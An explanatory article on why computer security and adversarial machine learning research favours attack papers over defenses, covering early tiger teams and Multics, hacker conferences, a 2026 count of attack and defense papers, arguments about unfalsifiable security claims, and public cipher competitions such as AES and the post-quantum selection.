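# Attack-focused publication culture in computer security and adversarial machine learning

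## What attacks and defenses are, and how breaking systems came to earn prestige

Computer security is the study of how to protect computers, and the information they hold, from people who would misuse them. Adversarial machine learning is a younger field that studies the same problem for systems that learn from data, such as image classifiers and chatbots. Researchers in both fields divide roughly into those who break systems and those who build protections, and those who break systems have long found it easier to gain recognition. Someone who defeats a famous product or a rival's recently published protection can expect to get a paper or a conference talk from it, and sometimes a job. Critics within the two fields complain that this draws effort away from protecting people. Defenders of the practice usually reply that nobody repairs a weakness until someone has demonstrated it.

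The argument is also relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, because alignment researchers propose safeguards and look for cases where those safeguards fail.

### The basic terms

An attack is a way of deliberately making a system fail. A defense is anything that prevents, detects or limits such failures. Most papers contain some of each, so *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) sorts them by their main contribution. It counts a paper as attack research if that contribution is finding, demonstrating or improving a way to exploit a weakness, and as defense research if it is preventing, detecting, reducing or ruling out such exploitation.

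A burglar who picks the lock on a front door is carrying out an attack, and the lock is a defense. How good a defense it is depends on the attacker, whom security researchers describe with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, the burglar might want to get in unnoticed, have hand tools and ten minutes, and never have seen the inside of this lock. The same lock may be excellent against that burglar but worthless against one with a power drill and no neighbors nearby to hear it.

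An attacker's knowledge of a system matters as much as their tools. An attacker with white-box access can see everything inside the system. If the system is a lock, this is a burglar who has bought the same model, taken it apart and obtained the maker's drawings. For a machine-learning system, the attacker has the code and the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how the system responds. An attacker with black-box access can only try things from outside and watch what happens.

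Now suppose the maker adds a specially shaped pin that jams ordinary picks, and hires ten locksmiths to test it. All ten use ordinary picks and fail. The maker has learned that the pin stops ordinary picks, as intended, but very little about what a burglar who knew about the pin would do. Such a burglar would file a new pick to get around it. This is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defense it targets.

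The lock with the special pin is a heuristic defense (some authors say "empirical"), meaning that the only evidence for it is that it has withstood the attacks people have tried so far. By contrast, an engineer can calculate from the bolt's thickness and the strength of its steel that no push below, say, 5,000 newtons will shear it. The calculation covers any tool that stays under that limit, including tools nobody has made yet. A certified defense has a mathematical guarantee of this kind, that no attack within a stated threat model succeeds. The bolt's guarantee does not cover lockpicks, which do not push on the bolt, and it holds only if the factory made the bolt that the engineer drew.

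### One success against a universal claim

An attack paper claims that at least one attack allowed by the threat model breaks the system, while a defense paper claims that all such attacks fail. Each claim is the negation of the other, but they need very different evidence. A researcher can establish the first by demonstrating one successful attack. Establishing the second by trial would require trying every allowed attack, which is impossible for any system of interest. Zhang describes defensive claims as implicitly universal, while attack claims need only be existential.

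Defenders are at a disadvantage even when each attacker is unlikely to succeed. Suppose 20 teams examine a new defense, and each independently has a 5% chance of breaking it. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the defense will probably be broken. With 50 teams, its chance of surviving is about 8%.

Even if journal referees had no preference between attack and defense papers, attacks would be easier to publish. Referees can run an attack and see the system fail, but to judge a heuristic defense they have to consider untested attacks, and there are always some. Defenses would also be easier to overturn, because a new attack can refute a defense at any time after publication, whereas a successful attack remains a valid result even if the system's maker later changes the design. The surplus of attack papers that Zhang finds in AI security is therefore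 not in itself a sign of prejudice.

Logic explains only part of what Zhang describes. In gradient inversion, for example, an attacker reconstructs private training data from the updates that participants send while jointly training a model. These attacks often work best when an update comes from a single training example, yet researchers expect a defense to hold up across broader and more realistic settings. Even if an attack has to succeed in only one case, referees could still require a realistic threat model. When they don't, the community adds its own bias to the one that follows from logic.

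How easily a defender's claim can be refuted also depends on its wording. If a locksmith calls a lock unpickable, one person picking it proves the claim false. One very quick burglar would not refute a report that a new pin raised the typical opening time from two minutes to forty for the dozen people who tried. With a certified defense, the proof covers all of *T*, so a critic has to argue that *T* is too narrow or that the product does not match the proof. Attackers take on the heavier burden when they claim that a technique opens every lock of a certain type, because a single lock that stays shut refutes them.

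### Tiger teams and the complaint against patching

Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so the machine had to prevent some users from reading secret files. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of an expert panel on this problem. The panel worried most about the malicious user, a person with a legitimate account who writes programs to get past the controls.

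Sanctioned groups called "tiger teams" were already testing for this by trying to break into computers that someone had proposed as secure. The panel thought little of them as a test, because their results depended heavily on who was in the team, and repairing the flaws they found gave no assurance that no others remained. Anderson wrote that if a team failed to get in, one could conclude only that the system's security was unknown. As of 1972, no known tiger team had failed.

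Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had managed that study, took part in such break-ins himself. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) described how team after team, working as ordinary users with limited access, found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On an IBM machine that held sensitive procurement files, his team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. Honeywell's Multics operating system had the best security design the team ever met. It checked whether a user's request was permissible before carrying it out, but the team changed the request after the check. The team also planted a trap door, a hidden way around the security checks, in Honeywell's master copy of the system. The trap door took fewer than ten instructions out of 100,000, and Honeywell could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked. Honeywell later produced a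 new Multics computer with every reported flaw corrected, but the team broke into it through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

Schell concluded that more tiger teams would not make the Air Force's computers secure. New people kept finding new holes after earlier teams had found all they could, and trying every possible program would take longer than the life of the sun. The designer had to find all the holes and the enemy only one, which Schell called "a rather unbalanced contest". He thought the greater danger would come later, when computers had improved enough for a tiger team to fail and somebody took the failure as proof of security. The routine of finding holes and filling them became known as "penetrate and patch". *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* describes it as the paradigm of early work in the field, and as a task that in most cases never ended.

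Schell's alternative was the security kernel, a small set of programs, typically ten to twenty routines, together with the hardware they control. Every request for information has to go through the kernel. Its designers write the access rules as a mathematical model and prove that, under those rules, no other program can get information it should not have, whatever that program does. An evaluator then has to check only that the kernel follows the model. The kernel was meant to provide what machine learning researchers, decades later, would call a certified defense. Schell was not neutral, since he wrote the article partly to protest that the Air Force had stopped paying for the work.

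Multics also provides evidence for the other side. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that the Air Force first approached Honeywell with a plan to improve the system's security, and Honeywell declined, saying Multics was already secure enough. The Air Force commissioned the break-in study to show otherwise, and it worked. Honeywell shipped the resulting improvements to every customer as part of the standard product, and in 1985 the improved system earned a B2 rating on the government's scale for secure computers. (The rating is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the Multics improvements had served as the main worked example of B2 when the scale was written.) Yet the same study had concluded that Multics needed rebuilding around a security kernel before anyone used it in an open environment. The people who did the break-ins thought this redesign mattered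 most, but the Air Force ordered the project to stop in August 1976.

### Conferences, contests and jobs

Tiger teams worked for clients, but in the 1990s people who broke into systems began to gain a wider audience. In *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman trace much of this change to Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin founded in 1993, where anyone could post a security flaw for everyone else to read. Engineers with NASA email addresses argued there with hackers who used aliases. As companies began to hire for security, some hackers dropped their aliases to get credit under their real names.

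Conferences gave hackers another place to present attacks in public. Rosenzweig's *Reflections on DefCon and Black Hat* (2014) describes Black Hat as the more "corporate" adjunct to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Admission to Black Hat cost several thousand dollars, while DEF CON cost a couple of hundred, almost always paid in cash. Black Hat first met in 1997, according to Tenable's *Conferences Fuel Your Passion* (2012). There, that summer, a hacker known as Hobbit went through a long list of flaws in Microsoft's products, and a Microsoft director in the audience interrupted twice to object. Before DEF CON opened, Microsoft employees had dinner with three of their loudest critics, one of whom nearly walked out. The campaign against Microsoft continued for years. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft was recruiting from the hacker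 scene. A member of L0pht, a Boston hacking group, described the new policy to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them".

Goerzen and Coleman's account relies in part on interviews with the hackers and portrays them favorably. It also gives weight to the dotcom boom and to government spending after September 11, 2001. According to the publisher's summary, the full study, *Wearing Many Hats*, credits the hackers' publicity stunts and work with journalists as well as their technical disclosures. Marcus Ranum, a security engineer, was critical of this development. Ranum (2000) complained that former "black hats", hackers who had worked outside the law, were making millions from their old attack tools while doing much the same things as before.

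Pwn2Own awards cash prizes for this skill. To "pwn" a device is to take control of it, and contestants do so in public, against products on sale, using zero-days, which are flaws the maker does not yet know about. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) reports that the October 2026 contest in Cork drew more than 60 entries and had a live leaderboard. AI coding agents were among the targets. The organizers paid $1,262,000 for 98 zero-days (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*), an average of nearly $13,000 each. Attacks on one phone, Google's Pixel 10, earned $560,000 of the total, according to *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026). It is hard to see how such a contest could reward the engineers whose product survives, since surviving it is no better evidence of security than a tiger team's failure to break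 in was.

*MIT Technology Review* reported from Las Vegas that a truly novel attack could bring notoriety, cash and several job offers, but that some speakers at Black Hat and DEF CON thought the obsession with breaking in had gone too far; LinuxSecurity preserves the opening of the article. These speakers wanted their colleagues to take more interest in defense, which didn't carry the same prestige. Iftach Ian Amit made that case at Black Hat in 2012, in a talk called "SexyDefense". Alertra's *Can Defensive Hacking be Sexy?* names a second advocate, John Flynn, who managed intrusion detection at Facebook, and reports that both wanted less emphasis on showing off break-ins and more on the ability to detect them.

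Conference organizers had begun to make some room for defense by then. The 2012 program from Black Hat (2012) has a track called "Defense" next to one called "Breaking Things". Dark Reading took the new track as one of the surest signs that hard-core hackers were starting to care about defense, but complained that many conferences still had no time for speakers who had neither broken into something nor suffered a break-in. A CNET headline from August 2011, included in a press list from Black Hat (2011), announced that Microsoft was offering $250,000 for defense research. Attackers also did not have high standing everywhere. In *Thoughts on Offensive Security Research*, 0x0atang (2017) found that colleagues in computer architecture and systems research tended to regard attack papers as brutish and unconstructive, but admits to having asked only a handful of people.

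### Two expectations

The case for publishing attacks began with locks, before computers existed. In 1853 Charles Tomlinson, whom 0x0atang quotes, argued in a treatise on lockmaking that honest people ought to know how locks fail, because thieves would surely be the first to use the knowledge. Errata Security's *Why the "Penetrate and Patch" idea is not only great, but also essential* (2008) defended the modern practice against Marcus Ranum on similar grounds. A reader comment on Schneier's *Marcus Ranum's "The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security"* (2005) quotes Ranum's view that paying hackers to break into systems, and buying their books, discourages hacking about as well as bread crumbs under the stove get rid of cockroaches.

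The two sides disagree about what happens after a public attack. Tomlinson's side expects the attack to expose false security and force improvement. Makers who ignored arguments will respond to a demonstration, as Honeywell did, and users will get better protection sooner. The other side expects attacks to draw talent and credit away from practical protection and to discredit partial defenses. An expert can pick most front-door locks, but people are still right to lock their doors because most burglars are not experts. A research community that discards each defense as soon as one expert breaks it may end up with many published attacks and no defenses to use.

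Counting papers cannot decide between these expectations, because an attack has to succeed only once while a defense has to withstand every attack, so many attacks and broken defenses would be published either way. Deployed security, meaning how well systems in real use withstand attack, is better evidence. It requires finding out what protection users eventually got and whether the people who built it were responding to the attacks or would have built it anyway. Their reasons are seldom easy to establish. Multics is an unusually clear case because of Honeywell's refusal before the break-in study, and even there the attacks led to one improvement but were not enough to save another.

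## Whether security publishing favors attacks, and whether defense lacks a science

Most people who complain that security research favors attacks argue from experience, but Zhang counted the papers cited in surveys of AI security and found more on attacks than on defenses. The size of the gap depends heavily on which surveys are included, and the count doesn't explain why researchers publish what they do. Some critics have a deeper worry that security has no reliable way to tell useful protections from useless ones. If they are right, publishing more defense papers would not help much.

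### Counting attack and defense papers

Zhang began with 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, which are surveys that organize existing research on a topic. Zhang judged whether each cited work mainly contributed an attack or a defense, based on its title, the survey's description of it and sometimes its abstract. Excluding datasets, benchmarks, other surveys and papers without a clear emphasis left 644 distinct attack papers and 518 distinct defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper.

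The surplus of attacks was larger at security venues, with 189 attacks to 90 defenses (2.10 to 1). All four leading security conferences had more attacks than defenses, with ratios ranging from 1.95 to 1 at ACM CCS to 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security. AI venues were close to even, at 332 to 297 (1.12 to 1), and some of the largest, such as NeurIPS (0.82 to 1), had more defenses than attacks. Computer vision conferences were the exception among AI venues, with a ratio of 17 to 1 at ECCV. Zhang concludes that both the subject matter and the habits of each research community affect the balance.

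Attack and defense papers appeared in similar numbers until about 2015. Attack papers then outnumbered defense papers, by the widest yearly margin in 2021. The gap narrowed afterwards, but Zhang warns against concluding much from this because surveys take years to include new work.

Zhang's appendix gives the counts for each of the 16 sources, so readers can check the headline figure. The columns add up to 787 attacks and 563 defenses, a ratio of 1.40, but they count papers that appear in several bibliographies more than once. Removing the repeats takes out 143 attack entries and only 45 defense entries, which lowers the ratio to 1.24. The larger number of repeated attacks would fit Zhang's suggestion that attacks keep their prestige longer than defenses. But it may only mean that several surveys covered the same attacks. Two of the 16, for example, deal with gradient inversion.

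Two sources have an outsized effect. A survey of pitfalls in evaluating black-box attacks supplies 172 attacks and 5 defenses, more than a fifth of the whole attack column. A survey of certified robustness, meaning certified defenses for neural networks, supplies 19 attacks and 162 defenses. Leaving out one or the other moves the ratio a long way:

| Sources counted | Attacks | Defenses | Attacks per defense |
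|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, repeats removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16, repeats kept | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the black-box attack survey | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the certified-robustness survey | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Attacks outnumber defenses in every version, but the margin ranges from a tenth more to nearly twice as many. The median, about 1.8 attacks per defense, is steadier because the two extreme surveys barely affect it. Twelve of the 16 sources cite more attacks than defenses according to the appendix figures, although Zhang's text gives 11.

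The ratio also depends on how surveys label tools. Zhang classes tools for evading facial recognition as attacks because they make a recognition system fail. Someone using such a tool to avoid surveillance would probably call it a defense. Swapping the attack and defense counts for that survey lowers the ratio with repeats kept from 1.40 to 1.26.

The comparison between venues has the same weakness. Work on certified robustness appears mostly at machine learning conferences, so a single survey probably accounts for much of the lean toward defense at NeurIPS. A ratio of 17 to 1 may be based on a single defense paper.

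Zhang also examined a second set of ordinary surveys and reports an average of 2.15 attacks per defense. This figure overstates the imbalance in the literature because it is an average of ratios. If one survey cites 20 attacks and 10 defenses, and another cites 10 attacks and 20 defenses, the totals are equal, but the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys for which Zhang calculated a ratio gives 627 attacks and 374 defenses, or 1.68 to 1. The appendix also lists a survey of machine unlearning (making a model forget some of its training data) with 14 attacks and 68 defenses, but gives no ratio for it. Including it lowers the overall ratio to 1.45 to 1. Zhang describes the set as 21 surveys, but the appendix lists 24, and the three extra ones have counts only for defenses.

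### From counts to incentives

Zhang concludes that AI security should reward defense research better, but published papers are only indirect evidence about incentives. Suppose a conference accepts 60 attack papers and 30 defense papers. If researchers submitted 300 of each, the referees accepted attacks at twice the rate of defenses. If they submitted 400 attacks and 200 defenses, the referees accepted both at the same rate, and the difference came from what researchers had chosen to work on. Zhang counts only papers that surveys cite, and acknowledges that this count reflects how survey authors see the field and does not directly measure the field's output.

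Zhang offers several explanations for the surplus of attack papers besides the heavier burden of proof on defenders. Attackers can find something novel more easily because every new model or interface is a new target. After OpenAI released its GPT models, for instance, researchers produced a surge of papers on membership inference (working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data), many with weak evaluations. Attacks can also be cheaper. A university laboratory can extract a neural network from a chip by taking physical measurements with off-the-shelf equipment, while protecting the chip may require redesigning it, which academics are not well placed to do.

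Industrial secrecy also distorts the record, because companies have good reason to protect their models and little reason to explain how they do it. A survey of attacks that steal models from phones and other devices found several kinds of threat for which its authors knew of no industry defense, but such defenses may exist unpublished. This weakens Zhang's case somewhat. If companies keep their defenses secret, surveys would show more attacks than defenses even when most products were well defended.

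More direct evidence about referees is scarce. Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues, in *Flawed, but like democracy we don’t have a better system*, asked security experts how they review papers, conducting 21 interviews according to Doupé's *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*. Le Pochat and Joosen (2023), in *Analyzing Cyber Security Research Practices through a Meta-Research Framework*, report that novelty was the only standard most reviewers shared, while their reasons for rejecting papers were more varied and more concrete. Le Pochat and Joosen also cite the interviews as evidence of a belief among researchers that attack papers are accepted more easily than defense papers. This belief doesn't establish that acceptance rates differ, and some pressures work against attack papers. A company with a vulnerable product may ask researchers to delay or drop publication, and one team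 reported that referees rejected its paper because the team had already made the vulnerability public.

Simha Sethumadhavan, a computer scientist at Columbia University, used an invented reviewer called "Rev. B" in a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today to describe how defense papers are treated. Rev. B wants every defense to stop the strongest possible attacker, never raise a false alarm and come with a formal proof, and sees no point in publishing a heuristic defense that somebody will break by next year's conference. Sethumadhavan replies that spam filters and credit card fraud detection are useful despite their mistakes. After serving on nearly twenty program committees, Sethumadhavan says that no real reviewer fully matches this deliberate exaggeration, but that reviewers occasionally show traces of the attitude.

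*Four decades of security and privacy research* (Demir, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough check on the trend from a much larger collection of papers. It used software to sort 13,134 papers from 11 security conferences into 100 topics. In the 1980s the growing topics included trusted computing and the control of information flow, both protective. Between 2014 and 2023 they included adversarial attacks on neural networks and processor side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from physical traces such as how long a computation takes. Organizing research around attacks has evidently become common. But a topic's name doesn't show whether its papers are about attacks or defenses. One large topic, for example, combines code reuse attacks with control flow integrity, a defense against them.

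Zhang considers two objections to the call for more defense research. One is that attacks should come first in a young field, because nobody can defend a system without knowing how it fails, and premature defenses give false confidence. Zhang replies that researchers have spent years mapping threats such as adversarial examples, and that the gap between attacks and defenses widened as the field grew, when it should have closed. The point about the gap is weak, because the gap can widen as the field grows even if the ratio of attacks to defenses stays the same. At a constant 1.24 to 1, a year with 20 papers has about 11 attacks and 9 defenses, a gap of 2, while a year with 200 papers has about 111 attacks and 89 defenses, a gap of 22.

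The other objection is that the shortage is in deployment. Many published defenses go unused because they slow systems down, cost too much or require new hardware, and more papers would not change that. Zhang partly accepts this and widens the proposal to include engineering and maintenance, but insists that defenses known only inside companies don't add to shared knowledge. This objection is stronger than the first because it implies that publishing more defense papers doesn't necessarily give people more protection. Zhang leaves open which incentives would help.

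### A claim that no observation could refute

More defense research would be worth funding if researchers could tell which defenses work. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research thinks they can't tell whether much of security experts' advice works. His *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) starts from the limit Anderson's panel saw in tiger teams, that surviving attacks never proves a system secure.

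To refute the rule that a secure password must have at least eight characters, including digits and symbols, someone would have to produce a secure password that breaks it. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. But a defender of the rule can always answer that nobody has guessed the password yet.

Let *Y* be the set of passwords that will never lead to a break-in, and *X* the set of passwords that follow the rule. If the rule is necessary, every member of *Y* is also in *X*. A counterexample would be a password in *Y* but outside *X*. Nobody can ever produce one, because a break-in shows that a password is not in *Y*, but no observation can show that a password is in *Y*.

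Claims of sufficiency, by contrast, can be refuted. A single break-in through a password that follows a rule disproves the claim that any password following that rule is safe. Attack research can show in this way that a protection is not enough, but it can't show that a protection was never needed. Herley concludes that security advice only accumulates, because new attacks keep adding measures and no observation removes any.

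The resulting list can become impossible to follow. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a leak at one site from affecting the others. But a person with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to memorize 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi. (The passwords account for 4,000 bits, and remembering which belongs to which account takes the other 525.) Nobody can do this, so it can't be necessary for the people who have avoided trouble, but experts kept recommending it.

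One response is to define security as something measurable, such as calling a password secure if it withstands 100 trillion guesses. There are only about 309 million passwords of six lowercase letters, so all of them fail, while there are about 6.6 quadrillion strings of eight keyboard characters. A rule requiring longer passwords now looks better, but only because of the definition. Whether a short password leads to a break-in still depends on whether an attacker can make that many guesses, which usually requires first stealing the site's file of scrambled passwords. Herley points out that a successful attack can show that an assumption about what attackers *cannot* do is wrong, but no observation can do the same for an assumption about what they *can* do.

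Supporters can also shield weaker claims from refutation, such as "changing your password regularly improves security". If people who change their passwords suffer as many break-ins as people who don't, a supporter can reply that the measure may help only in an emergency, as a lifeboat does. Attackers may also have found an easier way in, or the attack may be so rare that researchers would have to follow millions of users for years to see a difference. Herley proposes stating beforehand the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. A supporter of regular changes could predict, for instance, that among accounts whose old passwords have leaked, those with new passwords will suffer fewer break-ins.

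This remedy also shows the limits of the impossibility result, which applies only to claims about an indefinite future. A prediction that accounts with short passwords will suffer more break-ins over the next year could turn out false. Herley mainly criticizes how experts justify their advice, and could find no organization that backed its password guidance with evidence of better outcomes.

The ratchet is also somewhat less rigid in practice than in the proof. Many organizations made users change their passwords every few months, assuming this would lock out an attacker who had the old password. Yinqian Zhang (not the Zhang who counted papers) and colleagues found that they could often guess the new password from the old one. Their attack removed the main reason for this defensive measure, although by Herley's argument it could not prove the measure unnecessary.

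Marcus Ranum objected to "penetrate and patch" because repairing flaws one at a time leaves a bad design as bad as before. He argued that if the method worked, heavily attacked products would have run out of flaws long ago. If his objection means that good design is necessary for security, no observation could refute it. But it also implies that years of patching will not make new flaws noticeably harder to find, which can be tested. Whether that prediction holds depends largely on how many flaws a program has. Fixing ten flaws removes a fifth of them if there are 50, but makes almost no difference if there are 50,000.

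### Whether security research is scientific

The US Department of Defense asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, whether cybersecurity could have a scientific basis. In its 2010 report, JASON found that the field had no generally accepted way of reporting experiments so that others could repeat them. The group also held that cybersecurity has no fundamental laws like those of physics, because it is human-made.

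Governments then funded programs called "science of security". In 2017, Herley and van Oorschot reviewed the results in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* and found no agreement on what the name meant. As far as they could tell, work done under it was no more scientific than other security research. They mention a workshop whose organizers tried for three years to make authors state their hypotheses explicitly. The effort had almost no effect, because enforcing the rule would have left the workshop without papers.

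Some researchers think security needs more mathematics. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, wanted systems whose security follows from first principles, and considered cryptography close to a model for this. Herley and van Oorschot reply that a proof applies to a mathematical system rather than the real one people use. For example, researchers broke a version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, that others had proved secure. The proof did not cover how real software reports errors. Herley and van Oorschot still think proofs are valuable, because they narrow the doubt to a short list of assumptions that people can check.

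They are at least as critical of untested common sense. The advice to put capital letters, digits and symbols in passwords goes back to the late 1970s, when it was expected to push people toward random strings. Hardly anyone checked for the next three decades, and when researchers finally did, they found that the rules did not have that effect. Part of the delay came from other advice from the same source, to store passwords only in scrambled form, which made it hard to see what people were choosing.

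Jonathan Spring, Tyler Moore and David Pym took a more favorable view in 2017. According to Le Pochat and Joosen, they examined the usual reasons for denying that security can be a science, such as the lack of natural laws and the difficulty of running or repeating experiments, and found that these rely on an outdated picture of science. They argued that security researchers are already doing good science on a modern view of it. Herley and van Oorschot also reject the idea that security is too special for scientific methods, and point out that biologists study pathogens that evolve. The two sides still disagree about how well security researchers apply those methods now. The password rules are strong evidence for the critics, at least in that part of the field.

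*Guarantees in Security* (2024) gives attacks a central place in the science of security, proposing that claims about security should develop through refutation. It draws on Karl Popper, who thought that scientific theories advance when people refute them, and Imre Lakatos, who thought that even mathematical theorems develop through counterexamples. If security works this way, a field full of successful attacks might be healthy. Herley and van Oorschot also want researchers to try harder to refute claims, but they complain that many attack papers don't identify a claim that anyone held. Breaking a system that everybody already considered weak teaches experts very little compared with breaking one they believed secure.

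### What makes an attack worth publishing

*Ethics in Security Vulnerability Research* (2010) described a "culture war" over the value of looking for flaws in products. In *The Research Value of Publishing Attacks* (2012), David Basin and Srdjan Capkun defended attack papers, particularly those that offer broad new insights. Schneider accepted in 2013 that somebody has to find flaws, but added that "we should be careful not to portray the activity as research".

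Herley and van Oorschot illustrate the difference with return-oriented programming. Many engineers had assumed that an attacker who could not insert new code into a program could not make it do anything malicious. The attack refuted this general belief by stringing together fragments of the program's own code, and designers of defenses had to revise their thinking. A paper that reports another programming mistake in another product doesn't refute a general belief. Such papers also tend to leave readers to infer what defenders should do. For example, showing that a side channel can leak a key doesn't establish whether everyone needs protection against it, or only banks, or nobody outside a laboratory.

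Jonathan Spring proposed a gentler standard in *Attack papers are case studies* (2018), on the blog Bentham's Gaze. Doctors and astronomers have learned a great deal from individual cases, and Spring thinks attack papers deserve the same respect and caution. A case study is good evidence that something can happen, but poor evidence of how often it does. Researchers who take control of one car over the internet, for example, have not shown how many other models are vulnerable or whether any criminal would bother. Spring adds that almost any case is useful in a field without a theory, but once a theory exists, a case should test a prediction that lacks evidence or challenge part of the theory. This supports Zhang's view that another attack is worth less in an area that researchers already understand well.

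Some computer architects, who design processors, have had to defend attack papers. Adrian Tang, who blogged as 0x0atang about his colleagues' dislike of such papers, responded with Sethumadhavan on Computer Architecture Today in October 2017. They had heard more than one respected researcher ask whether finding a bug was really computer science. Such attitudes suggest that the prestige of attacks varies between research communities, which agrees with the differences Zhang found between conferences.

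Tang and Sethumadhavan rate an attack more highly if it reveals a new class of weakness, needs little access or preparation, or can run automatically. They also value attacks that teach students how systems work, and they expect researchers to warn the manufacturer before publishing. An attack that does poorly on most of these criteria can still matter if it affects enough people. The car attacks were not very novel, because they used buffer overflows, a familiar kind of programming error. But they exposed a design mistake that manufacturers had made by connecting the circuits that control the brakes to components that were on the internet. Tang and Sethumadhavan credit the attacks with improving the security of newer cars.

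They make a similar claim for their own work, though they are not neutral judges of it. In 2015 they showed that a web page could carry out a side-channel attack on a visitor's computer through the browser. Several major browsers then added protection, using a method that a paper at a computer architecture conference had suggested as a possible fix in 2012.

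## Cryptography: public attacks that selected and repaired standards

Within computer security, publishing attacks has worked best in cryptography, the design of methods for keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Since the late 1990s the US government has chosen its most important cryptographic methods by inviting the whole profession to break the candidates, and much of the world has adopted the chosen methods.

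A cipher uses a secret number, called a key, to scramble a message so that only someone with the key can read it. With a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver share one key. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys, one public and one that its owner keeps private. This lets two strangers agree on a shared secret over an open line. It also allows digital signatures, which the owner makes with the private key and anyone can check with the public one.

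### Choosing a standard by attacking the candidates

IBM designed the earlier US standard cipher, DES, in the 1970s with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. The designers kept some of the reasons for their choices secret, and outsiders suspected a hidden weakness for years. The main weakness was the short key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

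The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had begun looking for a replacement the year before. It published its requirements and invited anyone in the world to submit a fully detailed design. Fifteen designs qualified in August 1998, and cryptographers then attacked them. Many of the attackers had submitted candidates of their own, so they had a reason to discredit the others. When a team from Deutsche Telekom presented its entry, Magenta, at the first conference, audience members found a weakness almost at once. NIST cut the field to five in 1999. After another year of attacks and speed tests, it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

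Choosing standards by public competition removes much of the conflict between attack and defense. Attackers still publish papers, but the winner's designers become at least as famous, and many people both design and attack ciphers. Breaking a candidate also harms no users, because it is not in use yet.

NIST repeated the procedure for public-key cryptography. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods then known. Nobody could build one, so the threat stayed theoretical for decades. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, recounts that in 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA, a method from 1978, to elliptic curves, which allow smaller keys. Ten years later the agency told those who had not yet moved not to spend much on switching and to prepare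 instead for quantum-resistant methods, none of which had been standardized yet.

In 2016 NIST called for post-quantum designs, which are meant to withstand a quantum computer, and accepted 69 for the first round. It eliminated most of them over the next five years and announced its first four choices in July 2022. In August 2024 it published three finished standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. In March 2025 it selected HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

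### Rainbow and SIKE

Two candidates failed near the end. The public key in Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, is a long list of quadratic equations. Signing a message means solving them, which is easy only for someone who knows their hidden structure. Rainbow was one of three finalist signature schemes when Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022). In that time, his attack recovers the private key from a public key at the lowest proposed security level. Larger keys would have been harder to break, but Rainbow no longer had much to recommend it, and NIST dropped it.

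SIKE lasted a few months longer. Its users agreed on a key by following secret maps from one elliptic curve to another. To arrive at the same key, they had to publish what their maps did to certain points. In July 2022, the same month NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a 1997 theorem to recover the secret from those points. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the complete break took an hour on a laptop.

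The method behind SIKE dated from 2011, so it had survived for eleven years. Surviving that long is strong evidence of security only if many people with the right knowledge have been attacking the design throughout. In SIKE's case, few cryptographers knew the 1997 theorem, and few of the mathematicians who knew it were working on ciphers. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, thinks the same shortage affects all of public-key cryptography, because too few people have ever worked on its hard problems, even the older ones.

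Christophe Petit had given a warning in 2017, when he showed that the published points were enough to break some unusual variants of the method, though not SIKE itself. NIST had also held back from choosing SIKE. When Google and Cloudflare tried it on real web traffic in 2019, they combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have had to break both. These precautions limited the damage, but nothing in the procedure guaranteed that someone would find the attack before SIKE became a standard. A cipher that wins a competition is still a heuristic defense, trusted because many people who knew its full design tried to break it and failed.

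### Why a break has a size

Cryptographers measure security by the number of computing steps that the best known attack needs. AES with a 128-bit key (AES-128) has 2^128 possible keys. A million machines, each testing a billion keys per second, would take about 11 million billion years to try them all. An attack that needs only 2^127 steps would cut this to about 5 million billion years. Cryptographers would call that a publishable break because it is faster than trying every key, but nobody would need to replace the cipher.

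In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger described an attack on AES-128 that is nearly four times faster than trying every key, taking about 2^126.1 steps. Banks and browsers continued to use AES.

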